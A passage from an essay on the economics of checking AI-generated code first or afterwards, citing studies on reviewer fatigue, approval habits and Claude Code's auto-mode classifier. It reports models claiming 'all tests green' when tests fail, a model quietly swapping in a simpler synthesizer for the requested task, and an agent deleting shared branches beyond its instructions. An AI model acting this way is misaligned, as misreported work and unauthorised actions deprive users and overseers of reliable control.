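The table applies the formulas to a prototype that nobody depends on and to a database migration, which moves a company's live data into a new structure. All times are in minutes. In both cases, *p* is 0.1, *d* is 0.8, and *c* and *w* are 5.

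| | Prototype | Database migration |
|---|---|---|
| Damage if found after use (*R*) | 1 | 600 |
| Loss if never found (*L*) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average cost with no check | 10 | 100 |
| Average cost of checking afterwards | 7.1 | 73 |
| Average cost of checking first | 12 | 30 |

For the prototype, waiting five minutes would prevent an average of 0.08 minutes of damage, so checking afterwards loses less time. For the migration, the same wait would prevent an average of 48 minutes of damage. The two policies lose the same amount of time on average when *R* is 62.5 minutes. These inputs are illustrative. The programmer also has to count any damage that falls on customers.

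*R* is lower when a change is easy to undo. If a tested backup cut the time needed to repair the migration from 600 minutes to 50, checking afterwards would take 29 minutes on average and checking first would take 30. The backup helps only if somebody finds the error before customers have added much new data, because restoring the old copy would erase that data.

Some people reason this way informally. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland and not specifically programmers. About 11% described adjusting their trust to the situation. One respondent said they would trust ChatGPT "100%" when a mistake was acceptable but only "70-80%" when the answer had to be correct. High stakes are a good reason to check first, but they don't make the model wrong more often, so in the formulas they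 raise *R* and *L* without changing *p*.

### Uncertain error rates and long queues

A programmer rarely knows *p*, but often doesn't need a precise value. With the other inputs unchanged, checking the migration first takes less time on average whenever the error rate is above about 1%. Thirty clean runs can't rule out a rate of 9.5%, so they wouldn't justify dropping the check. For the prototype, checking first wouldn't be worthwhile even if every answer were wrong. The estimate matters most between these extremes. If *R* is 100 minutes, for example, checking first is better only when the error rate is above 6.25%.

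The error rate also changes over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, doubled its success rate on staff's hardest tasks between August and December 2025. A service can also get worse without warning. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the monitoring company Honeycomb, told LeadDev about a period when Anthropic accidentally served degraded answers. Users found the system "more stupid", but the decline didn't show up in response times or error counts.

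The time lost to waiting also varies. Honeycomb's developers were submitting about twice as many changes as a year earlier, with only about 40% more engineers, and a person had to review every change. Fong-Jones described a growing backlog. If a queue raised the time lost to waiting from 5 minutes to 60, checking the migration first would take 85 minutes on average, more than the 73 for checking afterwards. A sensible team would probably then move the migration to the front of the queue.

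### Reviewers who tire or relax

An 80% chance of finding an error is optimistic for many checks. LeadDev cites 2008 research by Capers Jones in which formal inspections found 60% to 65% of hidden defects and most forms of testing found about 30%.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how well 36 people with at least basic Python skills caught a coding agent's mistakes. Each person did six short tasks. In two the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied checks and had a comment explaining the fault, and in two it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

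Participants did more than run the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a member's charges. A test with a cancelled charge would have passed, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero.

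A run of good answers may make people less attentive. One interviewee in an earlier part of the study said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Paying less attention is partly reasonable after a long record of good answers, but not after just one. In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with a correct answer came in between. The second group contained six people, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, with 8% to 75% of participants fixing the defect depending on the task. Overall, participants were no better at finding silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

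Feedback may help programmers fix more silent defects. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They checked about as often as before, but they chose more relevant tests and understood the results better. Practice with the tasks could explain some of this improvement.

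Fatigue has a similar effect. "You cannot sit there and review code all day," Fong-Jones told LeadDev, because a tired reviewer starts approving everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each saw a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer normally would. The decline over a session is more informative than the overall rate, though testers who got through many requests may have been less careful from the start.

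The next table shows what happens to the migration if *d* falls to the levels in these two experiments. The experiments involved different tasks, so the results only illustrate how much *d* matters.

| Chance that the check finds an error | No check | Check afterwards | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 73 | 30 |
| 39% | 100 | 89 | 71 |
| 5% | 100 | 103 | 105 |

At 5%, neither check is worth doing. The team would need a better check, such as a trial migration on a copy of the database.

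### Checks that cost too much

The formulas assume that a programmer who adopts a policy always carries out the check, but people can skip it, and are more likely to when it takes effort. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) presents a formal model of this, in which people choose whether to solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer, or spend effort checking it. Over-reliance grows as people switch from checking answers to accepting them.

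An experiment suggests that easier checks reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) compared programmers whose editor displayed a program's values as it ran with programmers whose editor didn't. Six attempts to judge an AI suggestion failed, all in the group without the display. On one task, people accepted suggestions without examining closely enough what the code did. On another, they relied too little on the AI because they had no easy way to check its suggestions. Six failures are too few to show how large the effect is.

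The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a much larger randomised experiment, outside programming, that also supports this. The 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions, and they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. The report describes the experiment in its discussion of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it.

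*Waypoint* (2026) cites a study in which checking took up 22.4% of programmers' time in working sessions. Shorter code may not take proportionately less effort to check. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), programmers had a heavier workload when they used AI to help them understand code, and the extra load stayed roughly constant regardless of the code's size. The paper attributes the extra load to a second task, comparing the AI's output with their own understanding.

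Rejecting an answer can cost money as well. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh and watched 14 others at work. Token prices influenced which answers developers accepted, and about a fifth of those surveyed paid the whole bill themselves. Only 25% said they read every line thoroughly before running it. Those who read more carefully reported accepting buggy code less often (correlation −0.53). More experienced developers also tended to read more carefully, so careful reading may not explain the whole difference.

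A quick check can find more errors than a thorough one that people often skip. If a thorough review finds 80% of errors but people do it only half the time, it finds 40% overall, fewer than an automatic test that finds 50% and runs every time.

### A pull request from an unreliable colleague

Software teams already have a routine for checking code before using it. A developer makes a change on a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect the shared version, and opens a pull request asking to merge it. Someone else reviews the change before it is merged. One developer in the study by Latif and colleagues used this routine with Claude. For each feature, Claude wrote the code on its own branch, ran unit tests and opened the pull request. The developer tested the result by hand before merging it.

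Fowler argues that language models need close supervision because they will output "all tests green" when some tests fail. People often compare models to junior engineers, but he suggests that the personnel department would soon get involved if a junior engineer kept doing this. The remedy is to have the project's own systems run the tests.

Reviewing a model's code is only partly like reviewing a junior colleague's. LeadDev points out that someone reviewing a colleague's code engages with another person's reasoning and may learn something, whereas looking for subtle errors in machine output is demanding and unrewarding. This could make the review worse. A model may also produce far more code than a junior colleague could.

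Sam Aaron, who develops music software, gave LeadDev an example of what a casual review could miss. He asked a model to run an existing sound engine inside a web browser. Half an hour later he had a demo that played sound, and a reviewer who only listened to it might have approved it. But the model had failed to get the engine running and had built a simple synthesizer instead.

Aaron now works in two ways that resemble the prototype and the migration. He lets models generate rough prototypes freely, learns from them and throws them away. For the final software, he either writes the code himself or checks the model's work slowly at every step, and he never lets the model commit code.

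### Agents that take many steps

A coding agent may take hundreds of actions on one task. A programmer can verify before trusting the agent's work either by approving each action or by letting the agent work in an isolated copy of the code and approving the finished change. The second method counts as verifying first only if the agent changes nothing outside the copy before the review.

Approving every action soon takes a lot of time. If an agent takes 200 actions and each approval takes 10 seconds, the programmer spends about 33 minutes on approvals, not counting the interruptions to other work. Most of these approvals prevent nothing. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that use its models, and only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

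Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. The high approval rate is consistent with the experiment in which testers approved dangerous commands, but it doesn't prove that users were careless, because most individual actions are safe. Programmers have more to judge in a plan, and they may reject one only to ask for a change.

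Isolation avoids most of these decisions but has drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the agent can reach, must be configured for each new capability, and that tasks requiring network access break the isolation. A branch protects the shared code, but it can't recall a sent e-mail or restore a deleted database.

In auto mode, which became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, the check depends on what an action could damage. The agent can read files freely, and it can edit files inside the project because version control lets the programmer review and undo the edits. A separate model examines riskier actions, such as most shell commands, before they take effect. This is meant to prevent incidents like one in which a user asked an agent to clean up old branches and it deleted branches on the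 shared server.

The automatic check also makes mistakes. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Anthropic describes the check as an improvement for people who would otherwise skip approvals, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. The company still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems.

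### How habits change with experience

New users of Claude Code approve more actions individually than experienced users. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

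The new users' pattern resembles "verify before trust", applied one action at a time. The experienced users' pattern is closer to "trust but verify", since they let the agent act and step in when something goes wrong. But even among the most experienced users, more than half of sessions involved some manual approval. Users also interrupted the agent for reasons other than checking its work. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

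Anthropic interprets experienced users' higher rate of interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. It acknowledges that these users may also take on harder tasks, and that Claude Code required approval by default at the time, which pushed new users towards approving each action. The data compare users with different amounts of experience and don't show whether either group caught more errors.

Based on these findings, Anthropic argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer, but the evidence of fatigue supports its argument. A rule requiring approval before a result takes effect would be different and would match what many developers want.

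In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and didn't want AI in their work, and classified 1,535 responses by how much autonomy they allowed. The median response let AI produce work that would take effect only after the developer approved it. An agent that works freely on a branch but waits for approval before merging would meet this condition. About 26% of responses let AI proceed without required approval. Developers allowed less autonomy in design and planning, partly because mistakes there are hard to reverse, and more in testing and other quality work.

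### What each policy has in its favour

Skipping the check makes sense for code that will soon be thrown away. With an error rate of 10% and a five-minute check that finds 80% of errors, checking afterwards is worthwhile only if *L* exceeds *R* by more than 62.5 minutes. Skipping unimportant checks also leaves people more alert for the important ones. But if someone later puts the code into production, the possible loss rises and the programmer has to reconsider whether to check it.

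Checking afterwards can reveal faults that appear only in real use. Developers can limit the damage with a feature flag, a switch that turns on new code for a few users at first. Suppose this keeps *R* to 100 minutes, while *L* is 1,000 and the other values are as before. If a review before release finds 40% of errors and monitoring afterwards finds 80%, the average time lost is 70 minutes with checking first and 33 with checking afterwards. Fong-Jones favours checking afterwards for unpredictable systems and would rather build software that recovers from failures than try to prevent them all. But the approach depends on someone doing the later check. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed didn't look at much of an agent's work unless it failed.

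Checking first is safer when the programmer is unsure of the error rate. In the migration example, if the model is never wrong, the programmer waits five minutes for nothing. If it is wrong 10% of the time, a programmer who doesn't wait loses an extra 43 minutes on average. Checking first also protects customers who never agreed to the risk.

In *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems*, Alenezi (2026) reviews 23 studies and argues for building development around verification. In one of them, an experiment with 151 professional developers, AI cut the median task time by 30.7%. Other developers who later extended the code did about equally well whether or not it was written with AI. Alenezi treats this as support for more verification, but the experiment compared code written with and without AI, so it doesn't show what extra checking would achieve.

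### Mixing the policies

A team can check first wherever it can't undo a mistake and check a sample of the rest afterwards. If the team checks a share *s* of its answers afterwards, the average cost is

$$pL + s\,\bigl(c - pd(L-R)\bigr)$$

The cost changes at a constant rate as *s* increases, so by this formula it is always lowest when a team checks either everything or nothing. Sampling is still useful because it shows how often the model is wrong, a benefit the formula leaves out. Suppose a team checks 30 answers a week with a check that finds 80% of errors. If the error rate rises from 2% to 10%, the team will go from finding about one error every two weeks to more than two a week. It can then start checking every answer, or move the check to before use.

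The shop could combine all of this. Suppose an agent has to rewrite the e-mail function and reorganise the customer database. It edits the code on a branch and tries the migration on a copy of the data, without access to the live database. The programmer reviews the finished change and runs the Bob, Ann, Bob test before merging. A person then makes a backup, confirms that it can be restored, and runs the live migration. Before the shop sends discounts, someone compares the recipients with the sign-up dates, because the shop can't easily take a discount back. The team lets the agent's changes to the layout of an internal report go live immediately and looks at a few reports each week.
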